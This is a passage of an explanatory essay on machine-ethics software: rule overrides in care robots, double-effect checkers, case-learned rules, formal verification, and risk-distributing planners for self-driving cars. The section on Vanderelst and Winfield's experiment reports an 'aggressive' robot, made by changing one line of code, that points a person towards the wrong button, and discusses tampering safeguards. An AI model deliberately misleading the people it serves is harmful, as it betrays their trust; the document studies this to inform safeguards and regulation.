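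Their software uses a more careful procedure. They modified the action manager, the component of their robot architecture that carries out scripts, which are sequences of actions leading to a goal. It works as follows:

1. The action manager receives a script and a list of impermissible actions for the present context.
2. It checks each action in the script against the list.
3. If an action is on the list, it looks for a permissible alternative, which may require a completely new plan.
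4. If it finds none, it consults a moral reasoner, if the robot has one, about whether refusing to act would be morally worse than breaking the rule.
5. If the moral reasoner recommends an override, the robot performs the action, which stays on the list for next time. Otherwise, the script fails.

The care robot would first try something other than the painkiller, such as helping the patient into a more comfortable position. If that didn't work and the moral reasoner approved, it would give the painkiller and keep a record for the supervisor. A good human carer might do something similar, although Scheutz and Malle note that a carer's decision might also depend on empathy and on being able to justify it afterwards.

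The moral reasoner now has the difficult task of weighing the patient's pain against breaking a rule, and Scheutz and Malle don't specify how it should do this. If it uses a ranking or a penalty, it has the same problems as that method. The override still has advantages, because the robot breaks a rule only after looking for alternatives and records that it did so.

A second extension gives the action manager a list of forbidden states. Forbidding any state in which the patient is dehydrated is easier than listing everything that could lead to it. But the robot must then work out whether a goal implies a forbidden state, and this reasoning might never finish. The designer therefore needs to set a time limit and decide what the robot does when time runs out. The robot may cause the harm if it treats an unfinished check as permission, or fail to help if it treats the check as a ban.

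### Harm as a means or a side effect

The doctrine of double effect, which comes from Catholic theology, is a general test for actions that have both good and bad effects. Its central idea is that a person may sometimes cause harm as a side effect of doing good, but may not use the harm as a means to that good.

HERA (hybrid ethical reasoning agents) is a software library that can apply this test. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) describes its core as a model checker, a program that tests whether a logical formula is true in a given model. The designer supplies a model of the situation, and HERA contains the ethical principles as formulas. These include double effect, utilitarian calculation, the Pareto comparison and a version of Kant's rule about treating people as ends.

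Dennis and Fisher set out the conditions for double effect in Juno, a re-implementation of HERA. An action is permissible if:

- the action itself isn't bad
- none of its intended consequences is bad
- at least one intended consequence is good
- no bad consequence is a means to a good one
- the good consequences outweigh the bad ones.

The software tests whether one event is a means to another by switching off the supposed cause, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, and checking whether the effect still happens.

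*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) applies a different version of the doctrine to two trolley cases. In both, a runaway trolley is heading for two people on a track. In the first case, the agent can divert it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the second, the agent can push somebody in front of it, which will stop the trolley but kill that person. Each action kills one person and saves two, so a greater-number rule permits both.

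Their program tests whether a harm is a means by removing the harmed person from the model. If nobody is on the side track, diverting the trolley still saves the two people, so the death is a side effect and the program permits the action. If there is nobody to push, the trolley kills the two people, so the death is a means and the program forbids the push. It would forbid taking the organs for the same reason.

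This matches a common pattern in people's judgements. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord cite experiments in which many people followed the doctrine regardless of their backgrounds. However, their program took more than two seconds in total to do the calculations for diverting the trolley, while the e-puck's engine made a new decision every half second.

The conditions can also block an obviously good action. Dennis and Fisher used Juno to control a simulated smart home during a fire at night. The home could turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. The researchers gave people's safety a utility of 10 and having the lights on a utility of −1, because lights use energy. The home should have done both, since people could get out only with the lights on. But this made the lights a bad consequence that served as a means to a good one, so the software ruled out the safe evacuation.

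The other three options don't pass either. Turning on the lights alone has a negative total, and the remaining two achieve nothing good. This leaves the home with no permitted option, like a robot whose veto covers every option.

Dennis and Fisher say the team couldn't agree on a solution, but they now lean towards treating energy use as a separate consequence of the lights being on. The lights then have no negative utility, so using them as a means is acceptable. This fixes the smart-home case but creates a loophole in the trolley case. A designer could give "the trolley hits the person" a utility of zero and treat the person's death as a separate consequence. If HERA's test removes only the death, the collision still stops the trolley, so the death no longer counts as a means and the test permits the push. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test closes this loophole because it removes the whole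 person.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test also fails when the same person is both harmed and helped. Suppose an operation saves a patient but leaves her in pain as a side effect. If the program removes the patient from the model, nobody recovers, so it treats the pain as a means to her recovery and forbids the operation. They acknowledge that their definition becomes less intuitive when the cause and the effect involve the same objects.

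Double effect also gives surprising results when the robot tries to keep the walker from falling into the hole. If the robot pushes through two bystanders to reach the gate, the bumps are side effects, because it could have reached the gate if the bystanders had not been there. The bumps do less total harm than the fall would, so the doctrine permits the rescue. But if the robot bumps the walker herself to keep her out of the hole, the bump is a means of saving her. A literal version of the doctrine forbids this, even though she receives both the harm and the benefit. To permit it, the designer would have to combine the effects on each person before applying the test, or add a rule about consent.

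Checking the doctrine also requires knowing what the agent intends. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that each hit a dog to avoid a person. One has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do it whenever it can. Both cars act the same way, but only the one without that intention satisfies the doctrine. The program therefore can't check a system whose intentions it can't inspect. In the trolley simulations, the program derived the agent's intention from a duty to save both people, which the researchers had written in.

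Their program still can't handle uncertainty, and it leaves out the condition that the agent would rather not be in the situation at all.

A more practical limit of HERA, according to *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), is that a person has to build the causal model in advance and the robot can't change it when circumstances change. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) describes an extension by Lindner and colleagues that checks whole plans. It can be used to explain, for example, that a plan is impermissible because it involves lying, though the quality of the explanation depends on the quality of the model.

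### Learning the balance from cases

The Andersons' GenEth learns its rule from cases that ethicists have judged. The approach comes from the philosopher W. D. Ross, who thought that people have several prima facie duties, each binding unless another outweighs it.

In *GENETH*, Anderson and Anderson demonstrate the GenEth program with a system that reminds patients to take their medicine. When a patient won't take it, the system can notify an overseer or not. GenEth starts with no duties and treats all actions as equally good. The user then enters one case at a time.

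| Case | Preferable action | What GenEth adds |
|---|---|---|
| The patient will come to harm without the medicine and refuses it | Notify | A duty to minimise harm |
| The medicine gives a small benefit, and the patient doesn't want it | Don't notify | Duties to maximise benefit and respect autonomy |
| The medicine gives a large benefit, and the patient doesn't want it | Notify | A wider scale for benefit |
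| The medicine gives a small benefit, and the patient doesn't respond | Notify | A duty to maximise interaction |

The third case shows how the program learns. When benefit can score only +1 or −1, this case looks identical to the second but has the opposite answer. GenEth detects the contradiction and prompts the user to change one of the judgements, add a new feature or widen a scale. The user decides that a large benefit should score 2, which distinguishes the two cases.

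GenEth then looks for a rule that fits all the judgements. It subtracts one action's score on each duty from the other's, and starts with a rule so broad that every action is preferable to every other. It gradually raises the minimum differences until the rule excludes all the wrong answers and keeps all the right ones. In the final version, an action is preferable if at least one of these is true:

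- it is better by at least 1 on avoiding harm
- it is better by at least 1 on interaction
- it is better by at least 3 on benefit
- it is worse by no more than 1 on harm, autonomy and interaction, and by no more than 3 on benefit.

In the fourth case, notifying scores 1 for interaction and not notifying scores −1. The difference is 2, so notifying is preferable.

An ethicist could enter the organ case into GenEth in the same way. Suppose the ethicist first tells the program that it is better to save five people than one, and then that it is wrong to kill one person to save five. If the program records only the number of survivors, the two cases contradict each other. The ethicist would have to add a feature, such as whether an action uses a person as a means, and the learned rule would then include the constraint.

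A learned rule can also contradict itself on a new case. In *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, Anderson and Anderson (2015) give GenEth six cases about whether a car should take control from its driver. Under the rule it learns, an action is preferable if it does better than the alternative at either staying in lane or preventing imminent harm. If a car can avoid a pedestrian only by leaving its lane, swerving is preferable to staying because it prevents harm, but staying is also preferable to swerving because it keeps the car in its lane. The Andersons say that the rule comes from relatively few cases and that more would refine it, but someone has to notice which cases are missing.

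Hooker and Kim's main objection is that GenEth relies on moral intuition. They cite evidence that irrelevant details can influence people's intuitions, and argue that ethicists are no more reliable than anyone else. They admit in a footnote that one of their sources mostly concerns whether ethicists live up to their beliefs, rather than how reliable their intuitions are. In *Taking Principles Seriously* (2021), Kim, Hooker and Donaldson cite studies with more direct evidence that professional ethicists' judgements are also open to bias.

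The Andersons had given part of their reply in 2015. They argue that ethicists agree about many particular cases, and are more likely to agree on how machines should treat people than on how people should treat each other. Where ethicists disagree, the Andersons think machines shouldn't decide. Hooker and Kim answer that a machine may have to choose anyway, since not choosing is itself a choice.

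The reply works better for the medication system, which can leave a doubtful case to a person, than for the robot beside the hole. But even the medication cases are open to dispute. Hooker and Kim deny that notifying the overseer violates the patient's autonomy, because it doesn't stop the patient from doing anything. If they had judged the second case, GenEth might have learned a different rule. Comparing its answers with those of other ethicists would reveal such disagreements, but wouldn't show who was right.

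### Testing principles against facts

Kim and colleagues want to keep moral principles separate from what people think or do. A machine that learns from people who discriminate will learn to discriminate, and the fact that people discriminate doesn't show that anyone should. Their approach takes its principles from philosophy and its facts from observation and machine learning.

They begin with an action plan, which consists of an action and the reasons for it. They then derive a test proposition from each of three principles. A test proposition is a statement that must be true for the plan to be ethical.

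Under the generalisation principle, a plan is wrong if it could not work once everyone with the same reasons adopted it. For example, someone steals a watch from an open display because he wants it and can get away with it. If everybody in his position stole, shopkeepers would tighten security and he could no longer get away with it, so the theft is wrong. Similarly, an ambulance shouldn't use its siren on every trip if other drivers would then start to ignore sirens. A survey of shopkeepers or drivers could provide evidence of how they would react.

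The result depends on how the designer describes the reasons for an action. Hooker and Kim imagine an ambulance driver who uses his siren because he is late for an appointment with his boss. Few drivers are in exactly that situation, so the plan seems to pass the test. Hooker and Kim therefore require the most general description that fits the driver's real reasons, which might be that he wants to be on time for something important. For a machine, the programmer's reasons are the ones that count, and somebody still has to judge what they are.

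The autonomy principle forbids plans that are inconsistent with other people's ethical plans, unless those people have given informed consent. The utilitarian principle then requires the action with the highest expected utility among those that pass the other two tests. Which action that is also depends on the facts. For example, pulling out into traffic without waiting for a gap may be acceptable where drivers expect it, but elsewhere it could cause a crash.

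Kim and colleagues apply the autonomy principle to a driver who can brake for a pedestrian but has another car close behind. Failing to brake is inconsistent with the pedestrian's plans, all of which require her to avoid death or serious injury. Braking satisfies the principle because the car behind could stop in time, even if this is improbable. The driver should therefore brake, without considering utility.

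This test doesn't account for how many people are at risk or for the odds of a crash short of certainty. If the vehicle behind were a bus with 40 passengers and had a 99% chance of crashing, braking would still pass, because a crash wouldn't be certain. A greater-number rule might forbid braking in that case.

In the organ case, the autonomy principle forbids the killing because it would end all of the victim's plans. But taken literally, the principle also forbids refusing to operate, because the five patients' plans require them to survive too. The utilitarian principle can't resolve this conflict, since it applies only to actions that have passed the other tests. The designer would have to add a distinction between killing people and letting them die.

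## How to check that a system follows its rule

Suppose the robot at the gate detects three bystanders in its way, stays where it is and lets the walker fall. An investigator would want to know three things:

- **Did the choice follow from the scores?** Staying put has a total of 10 and closing the gate has a total of 12, so the robot followed the total-harm rule correctly.
- **Did the predictions match the world?** If one of the "bystanders" was a lamp post, closing the gate should have had a total of 8.
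- **Were the scores morally right?** If a bump deserves a 2 instead of a 4, closing the gate has a total of 6, and the robot should have closed it.

Engineers can sometimes prove that a system's choices follow from its scores. They do this through formal verification, which uses mathematical logic to show that a system meets a written specification. Such a proof doesn't show that the predictions are accurate or that the scores are right.

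### Checking every possible run

Ordinary testing covers only the runs that somebody tries. Winfield's team ran the e-pucks with two stand-ins 33 times, but another run might have gone differently. In model checking, a program checks whether a logical statement, such as "the robot never enters the hole", is true in every possible run of a finite model. Each state of the model specifies everything that matters, such as where the robot and the people are. The checker starts from the initial state and follows every possible action and chance event until it finds no new states. If the statement is false in some run, the checker can show the engineers that run.

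Dennis and colleagues used AJPF, a model checker for Java programs. The e-pucks ran Python software, so the researchers rewrote the consequence engine in Java. Because the physical arena had a potentially infinite number of states, they replaced it with the five-by-five grid described earlier. The hole was in the centre, the robot could move to any square in one step, and each of two simulated people had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at each step. The proofs apply to this new program, not to the one that controlled the e-pucks.

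The researchers used the checker to confirm that the robot always reached its goal. They couldn't prove that nobody ever fell, because a person fell in some runs. They then extended the model to record when a person was in danger and when the robot had a safe path to that person. With this addition, they proved that if the robot believes a person is in danger and reachable, that person doesn't fall.

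They proved this for each person separately, which they hadn't necessarily expected to be able to do. If both people moved towards the hole at once, the robot might have had to leave one of them at risk. But whenever both did so on the grid, the hole was between the robot and the second person, so that person didn't count as reachable. The proof therefore doesn't cover a choice between two people whom the robot could reach.

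The researchers also exported the model to PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, which calculates how likely an outcome is across all possible runs. The first person never fell, but the second fell with a probability of 0.71875. The robot's opening move to the far corner caused this difference.

On the grid, at least one person always stayed out of the hole, and both did about 28% of the time. With the physical e-puck, at least one stayed out 58% of the time, and both did 9% of the time. Dennis and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the crude grid, where the robot can get anywhere in one step. *Autonomous Agent Behaviour Modelled in PRISM* (2016), a case study of a drone, proposes taking the probabilities from small-scale simulations instead. That should make the model more realistic, but the results would still depend on how well the simulations match the world.

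### Checking the engine on its own

Dennis and colleagues also tested the consequence engine without the grid. They gave it four abstract actions, each of which could have any combination of four outcomes: a person in the hole, the robot in the hole, a person in a collision and the robot in a collision. Each action had 16 possible combinations, which made 16⁴ = 65,536 cases. The checker confirmed that the engine selected an action that put a person in the hole only when every other action did too.

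This check can catch some mistakes in the scores. If a programmer had accidentally scored a fall 4 and a collision 10, the engine would sometimes have let a person fall to spare them a collision, and the proof would have failed. But raising a fall's score from 10 to 500 would not affect the proof, even though it could reverse the choice at the gate.

The check also never compared one person falling with two people falling, because the engine didn't distinguish one human from another. Giving each person a separate entry would fix this, but every extra person adds two possible outcomes to each action, which multiplies the number of cases by 256. There are about 17 million cases with two people and more than a trillion with four.

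A deductive proof could avoid this growth by working from the formula instead of checking each case. The total-harm rule keeps only the options with the lowest sum, so it never keeps an option with a higher sum than another, however many people there are. Engineers would still have to show that the robot's program matches the formula.

### Aircraft that break the least serious rule

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, had already applied model checking to an uncrewed aircraft that ranks moral concerns by seriousness. In one scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. The numbers in the table show how serious each violation is, with 4 the worst.

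| Option | What it risks |
|---|---|
| Turn left | Damage to itself (1) and to the runway lights (2) |
| Turn right | Damage to itself (1) and hitting a member of staff (3) |
| Continue straight on | Hitting a crewed aircraft (4) |

The aircraft turns left, because the worst violation on that path is less serious than the worst on either of the others.

The proofs concern a different scenario, in which another aircraft, the intruder, approaches an uncrewed aircraft head-on. The rules of the air require a right turn, but the intruder keeps approaching. The uncrewed aircraft can then turn left, make an emergency landing or return to base. The checker covered cases in which the intruder appeared or disappeared at any point and each manoeuvre succeeded or failed. It confirmed that whenever the aircraft's chosen plan violated a concern, all the untried plans violated one that was at least as serious.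 Each proof covered 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds. The researchers did not determine how well the method would scale to larger problems.

The ranking leaves out the size of each harm, so a landing site that puts one person at risk ties with one that puts 50 at risk. The aircraft can therefore be proven to follow its policy even though its choice doesn't depend on how many people it might harm.

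This kind of proof also cannot detect a mistake in the ranking itself. The code printed for the brake failure lists the ranks in reverse, with 1 for hitting the crewed aircraft and 4 for damage to the uncrewed one. This is probably a mistake in the listing, because the paper reports that the aircraft turned left. But an aircraft that used those numbers would head straight for the crewed aircraft, and a proof that it followed its policy would still succeed.

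### Checking the rules themselves

Dennis and Fisher argue that asking the people affected to approve the rules isn't enough to avoid such mistakes. Their example is the smart home that wouldn't evacuate people from a fire. Its description looked straightforward, and they think many people would have missed the problem.

They also recommend checking scenarios in which the right answer is clear. For the smart home, the test is whether it always evacuates people during a fire, whatever the time of day. For an aircraft making an emergency landing, the team checked every combination of four possible landing plans and confirmed that the system would choose an empty road only if no empty field was available.

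The designer of the gate robot could check that it always closes the gate when there is only one bystander. This would expose some badly chosen scores, such as scores that treat a bump as worse than a fall. The check would be less useful with three bystanders, because the designer would first have to decide which answer was right.

Formal verification works best when the system has explicit rules. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) therefore recommends leaving high-level decisions to components that reason with explicit symbols, so that engineers can verify the choices. Dennis and Fisher think it may not yet be possible to formally verify systems that learn their ethics purely from data, although engineers can still test them.

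Dennis and Fisher suggest that a robot that learns its users' values but stores them as explicit rules could recheck itself against standard scenarios whenever the rules change. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* reported in 2020 that model checkers couldn't handle dynamic change in real time. A care robot might not need real-time checking for this purpose, since it could check new rules while charging and follow its old rules until the new ones passed.

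### Asking ethicists

Another approach is to ask experts whether they agree with a machine's decisions. Anderson and Anderson did this for GenEth, which learns its principles from cases that ethicists have judged. In their Ethical Turing Test, a machine passes if enough ethicists on a panel would have made the same choices as it did across several areas. Winfield and colleagues report that five ethicists took part and that agreement ranged from 75% to 100%. The most contested question was whether a health worker should accept a patient's decision about treatment or try to change the patient's mind.

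Unlike a proof, this test gives some evidence of whether the decisions are morally right. But five people are too few to show what ethicists in general think. If only 55% of all ethicists agreed with a decision, five chosen at random would still agree with it unanimously about 1 time in 20. Panels whose members share similar training or views would be unanimous more often. Even a large majority could be wrong, and since GenEth learns from ethicists, it may learn mistakes that the panel shares.

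According to Winfield and colleagues, Arnold and Scheutz object that the test covers only decisions, not the reasoning behind them. For example, if the larger group were on the right in every test case, a robot that counts people and a robot that always turns right would get the same marks. Winfield and colleagues share this concern and prefer verification. The two methods still complement each other, because verification can show which rule the robot follows and ethicists can say whether they accept it.

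Researchers have also compared language models with experts. *Are LLMs complicated ethical dilemma analyzers?* (2025) introduces a dataset of 196 dilemmas with expert opinions. It divides each opinion into five parts, including the key factors and the proposed resolution, so that researchers can compare more than the final verdict. This partly addresses Arnold and Scheutz's objection, but a model can write reasons that resemble an expert's without using them to reach its answer.

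### Changing one line of code

Even if a robot passes all these checks, somebody could later alter it. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) showed how easy this can be, using two NAO robots in a game. One robot stood in for a person and had to walk to one of two buttons without knowing which would bring a reward. The other robot, its assistant, knew which button was correct.

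The assistant had five options: do nothing, go to either button, or point to either button. For each option, it predicted where both robots would end up. It then gave each robot a score between 0 and 1, which was higher the further that robot would finish from the wrong button. Higher scores were better, unlike in the earlier experiments. The assistant combined the two scores into one value and chose the option with the highest value, provided that this was more than 0.2 above the lowest.

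The researchers produced three versions of the assistant by changing the single line that calculates this value.

| Version | Value of an option | If the stand-in heads for the wrong button | If the stand-in heads for the correct button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The stand-in's score | Points to the correct button | Does nothing |
| Competitive | The assistant's own score | Goes to the correct button itself | Goes to the correct button itself |
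| Aggressive | Minus the stand-in's score | Does nothing | Points to the wrong button |

The total-harm rule is just as easy to reverse. If a programmer replaced "lowest" with "highest", the robot beside the hole would stay put and let all three people get hurt.

A proof that the assistant picks the option with the highest value would succeed for all three versions. To distinguish them, the specification has to cover what happens to the person. For example, it could require that the chosen option leave the person at the wrong button only if every other option does too. Engineers would also have to check that the robot is still running the version they verified.

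Vanderelst and Winfield consider a safeguard that requires a robot to authenticate its ethical rules with a secure server and stops it from working if authentication fails. They think this would be feasible but wouldn't deter a determined hacker or unethical designer, so they call for regulation and legislation. The safeguard could still stop accidental changes and less skilled attackers.

They also argue that building ethical robots makes unethical ones easier to build. This is more convincing for the aggressive version, which has to predict how people will respond in order to mislead them, than for the competitive one, which already knows the correct button and can go straight there. Driverless cars also need to predict what people will do, so much of this risk would exist even if nobody tried to build ethical robots.

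Winfield and colleagues propose further safeguards for robots that reason about ethics. A panel of users, ethicists, lawyers and representatives of civil society would examine the rules or training cases. The robot would log every ethical decision, and people would review all of them during a probationary period. The e-puck's engine makes 7,200 choices an hour, so reviewers would need a way to pick out the ones that affected someone's safety.

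### Whether to call such robots ethical

Some critics who see these robots as merely safe also object to calling them "ethical". They argue that the word encourages people to imagine that a robot has understanding or compassion, and to forget that humans are responsible for what it does. They think moral competence matters in ambiguous situations that require understanding people and their social context, and that designers should keep robots out of those situations.

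The button game somewhat supports Winfield and colleagues' reply that an ethical robot embodies its designers' good intentions, because the three assistants had the same abilities and differed only in what their designers wanted them to do. But Vanderelst and Winfield also call robots tools and say that humans must always be responsible for what robots do, so the two sides agree on who is to blame.

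In their first paper on the aircraft, Dennis and colleagues conclude that "the agent will always make the most ethical choices", but they proved only that it follows the ranking they gave it. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) add "to the best of its beliefs", which allows for mistaken predictions but still assumes that the ranking is right. "Follows its stated policy" would be more accurate and less likely to mislead someone deciding whether to buy the aircraft.

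The critics' advice to keep robots out of ambiguous situations helps only the people who decide where to put a robot. A robot already at the gate can't avoid the decision, because if it stands still, the walker will fall.

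## Automated driving

A self-driving car makes decisions continually, and very few of them injure anyone, whereas the robot beside the hole makes one decision, and somebody will almost certainly get hurt if it chooses badly. When a car overtakes a cyclist on a two-way road, it has a small chance of hitting him if it passes close. Moving out reduces that chance but makes the car more likely to hit an oncoming vehicle, which endangers its own passenger and the other driver. Probably nobody gets hurt either way, but by moving out the car shifts some risk from the cyclist to two other people.

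In traffic, applying the greater-number rule mostly means comparing risks. Azim Shariff, a psychologist who has surveyed people about driverless cars, told Inside Science that such cars will seldom face life-or-death choices but will constantly shift risk from some people to others. *autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly*, a summary from the IEAI, an ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, gives braking and keeping a distance as everyday examples. Each of these risks is tiny, but cars take them so often that they add up.

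### A planner that distributes risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe software that calculates how much risk each manoeuvre puts on each road user. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2023. A trajectory is a path together with the car's speed at each point along it, and the planner chooses one in a loop:

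1. It generates many possible trajectories from the car's present position and speed, and calculates the risk that each one imposes on every road user.
2. It sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity. One test is whether the risk stays below a fixed limit.
3. It calculates a cost for each trajectory in the highest level that contains any.
4. The car follows the cheapest trajectory for one time step, and the planner starts again.

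The e-puck's consequence engine worked in a similar loop but treated each predicted outcome as certain. Here, the risk to a person is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do:

R = p × H

A neural network predicts each road user's most likely path, with a bell-shaped spread of other possible positions around it. The planner uses this prediction to calculate p, the probability that the car will collide with that person or vehicle.

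H runs from 0 (no injury) to 1 (the greatest possible harm). It depends mainly on Δv, the change in speed that a road user undergoes in the crash. For road users A and B with masses m and speeds v, meeting at an angle α, the change for A is:

Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 m/s hits a 75 kg pedestrian who is standing still, the pedestrian's speed changes by 9.5 m/s and the car's by only 0.5 m/s. The planner converts Δv into H with an S-shaped curve:

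H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the coefficients to American crash records, using the probability of serious injury as their measure. They fitted separate curves for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as cyclists. They deliberately left out age, gender and property damage.

A car may come close to the same cyclist at several moments, and the risks at those moments aren't independent. The planner therefore uses the highest value of p × H along the trajectory as the risk to the cyclist. If the values at three moments are 0.001, 0.003 and 0.002, it uses 0.003. This can be too low. If the three values were for separate collisions, only one of which could happen, the true risk would be their sum, 0.006.

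The limit in step 2 is the maximum acceptable risk. If overtaking the cyclist would exceed it, the car stays behind him. If every trajectory exceeds it, the planner drops to a lower level of validity, ignores comfort and journey time, and minimises the cost of risk. The car therefore always has a trajectory to follow, unlike a robot whose veto rules out every option. Geisslinger and colleagues don't propose a value for the limit. They point out that speed limits already set one implicitly, and that a car which accepted no risk would never move.

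### The four terms in the cost

Below the limit, the planner adds the cost of risk to costs for discomfort and lost time, so a quicker journey can justify a little more risk. The cost of risk combines four principles:

| Principle | Term | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk | J_B = average of everyone's R | Favours the lowest overall risk |
| Equality | J_E = average difference in R between two road users | Favours similar risks for everyone |
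| Worst-off | J_M = (highest H)^γ, with γ at least 1 | Favours avoiding the most severe injury |
| Responsibility | J_R = sum of r × R, with r from 0 to just under 1 | Gives less weight to people who caused the danger |

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

The weights w set how much each principle counts. Every trajectory in a scene involves the same road users, so ranking trajectories by average risk gives the same order as ranking them by total risk. The first term applies the total-harm rule to expected harm.

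The harm formula doesn't include the number of people in a vehicle. Unless the software lists passengers separately, it counts a bus carrying 40 people as one road user, so the planner can't favour the larger number of people.

A road user's responsibility, r, can come from three sources. Someone who breaks a traffic rule gets a higher r. The planner detects violations by checking whether the collision would happen somewhere that person could legally have been. Drivers get a small r just for bringing a heavy vehicle onto the road. A driver who could have avoided the crash, such as one who runs into the car in front, also gets some responsibility. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that the planner can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is running for his life.

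They say that their formula never makes the car seek extra risk for someone responsible for the danger without some benefit, but the version printed in 2022 can. The total-risk term is divided by the number of road users, but the responsibility term isn't. With three road users and r = 0.5, a jaywalker's risk R adds R/3 to the cost through the first term and subtracts R/2 through the second. Considering only these two terms, putting the jaywalker in more danger lowers the cost. Dividing the responsibility term by the number of road users as well would fix this.

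### Passing the cyclist

Invented figures for the overtaking car show how the principles can disagree. They are much higher than real risks, to keep the arithmetic readable.

| | Pass close to the cyclist | Move towards the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the cyclist | 1% × 0.6 = 0.006 | 0 |
| Risk to the passenger | 0 | 2% × 0.2 = 0.004 |
| Risk to the oncoming driver | 0 | 2% × 0.2 = 0.004 |
| Total risk | 0.006 | 0.008 |
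| Highest individual risk | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| J_B | 0.0020 | 0.0027 |
| J_E | 0.0040 | 0.0027 |
| J_M, if γ = 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Passing close creates less total risk and endangers one person instead of two. Moving out is better for the worst-off person and spreads the risk more equally. If the planner considered only total risk and equality, it would pass close whenever total risk had more than twice the weight of equality.

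The worst-off term, J_M, changes the comparison because it ignores probability. With all three weights set to 1, passing close scores 0.606 and moving out scores 0.205, where lower is better, and nearly all of each score comes from J_M. Suppose better steering cut the chance of hitting the cyclist from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. Passing close would then have less than a hundredth of the total risk, and the worst-placed person would be far safer too. But the worst possible injury would still be 0.6, so the car would still move out.

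Geisslinger and colleagues include γ to reduce this effect, since raising a number below 1 to a higher power makes it smaller. In this example, γ would have to be above 10 for the car to pass close. The software also needs a cut-off for what counts as possible, because a bell curve never reaches zero. Without one, hitting the cyclist would count as possible on both trajectories.

### What the simulations found

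Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and others designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner that minimised only the risk to its own car and a standard planner that ignored risk. They gave the principles equal weights but left out responsibility, because the other road users followed fixed paths and didn't react to the car.

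Most risks were close to zero, so the comparison covers the 100 highest for each group. The ethical planner put other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, at much less risk than the selfish planner did, while the risk to its own car was similar under both. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced the highest risks, because a crash does them more harm.

The method partly guarantees that result, since the researchers measured risk with the same model that the planner was minimising. The accidents in the simulation are a better test, and total harm to other road users in them was about the same under the ethical and selfish planners. There were too few accidents to show that the approach fails, but the lower calculated risks haven't yet led to clearly fewer or milder injuries for people outside the car.

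*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) proposes a planner that can minimise risk from any road user's perspective, and notes that earlier planners could not switch perspectives. This would let researchers compare the manoeuvre the planner selects from a cyclist's perspective with the one it selects from a passenger's.

### Claims instead of totals

*Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) proposes Ethical Valence Theory. In this theory, every road user has a claim not to be hurt by the car, and the claim is stronger the worse the injury would be. Each road user also has a valence, a rank for how acceptable the public finds it to protect that kind of person. A moral profile then determines how the car balances its passengers against everyone else.

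The theory applies only in a dilemma. The car has duties not to endanger its passengers, not to endanger anyone else and to obey traffic rules, and a dilemma arises when every available action breaks at least one of them. The paper gives two profiles:

- **Risk-averse altruism** protects the road user with the highest valence, as long as the passengers' own risk isn't severe.
- **Threshold egoism** protects the passengers, as long as the risk to someone with a higher valence isn't severe.

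A risk is severe if Δv exceeds a threshold taken from injury studies, such as 6.94 m/s (25 km/h) for hitting a pedestrian and 7.78 m/s (28 km/h) for a frontal crash.

In the worked example, a self-driving car carries a young passenger and two adults. It can hit another car carrying a young passenger and an elderly one, hit a young pedestrian, or hit a wall. The pedestrian ranks first by valence, the other car second and the self-driving car last.

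| Speed of the self-driving car | Risk-averse altruism | Threshold egoism |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | Hits the pedestrian | Hits the wall |
| 7.5 m/s | Hits the wall | Hits the pedestrian |

At the lower speed, neither collision would be severe, so each car follows its basic preference: the altruistic car hits the wall and the egoistic car hits the pedestrian. At 54 km/h, the altruistic car hits the young pedestrian because hitting the wall would put its passengers at severe risk. The egoistic car hits the wall at that speed because it would otherwise put the pedestrian at severe risk. A buyer who chose "altruism" might not expect the car to run over a pedestrian to protect its passengers.

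The paper's harm figures also allow a comparison with the total-harm rule, which the next table makes for the higher speed. Everyone has some expected harm even when the car aims elsewhere, because each action in the model has some chance of going wrong.

| Expected harm | Hit the other car | Hit the pedestrian | Hit the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | 7.02 | 2.46 | 12.64 |
| Other car | 15.12 | 1.68 | 0 |
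| Pedestrian | 1.57 | 12.57 | 1.57 |
| Sum, counting each road user once | 23.71 | 16.71 | 14.21 |
| Sum, counting all six people | 52.87 | 23.31 | 39.49 |

The car should hit the wall if each vehicle counts once, but it should hit the pedestrian if every occupant counts and everyone in a vehicle suffers the harm listed for it. The choice therefore depends on how many people are in each vehicle, and the car may not have that information.

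Evans and colleagues deliberately avoid adding up different people's claims. They take from Scanlon's moral theory the rule that a reason for acting must concern the action's effects on individual people. Numbers still matter when they rank groups, because the vehicle with more people in a high category has the higher valence. But the larger group doesn't always rank higher. In their example, a vehicle with two people outranks one with three because it has an elderly passenger where the other has two adults.

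The ranking of valences is the most disputable part of the theory. Evans and colleagues based it on survey evidence that people in Western societies prefer to spare the young and the vulnerable, and they accept that such criteria may be unlawful. They also discuss Noah Goodall's example of a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists. If the car hits the one wearing a helmet because he is more likely to survive, it gives riders a reason not to wear helmets. Cars that minimise harm in each crash could therefore increase harm overall.

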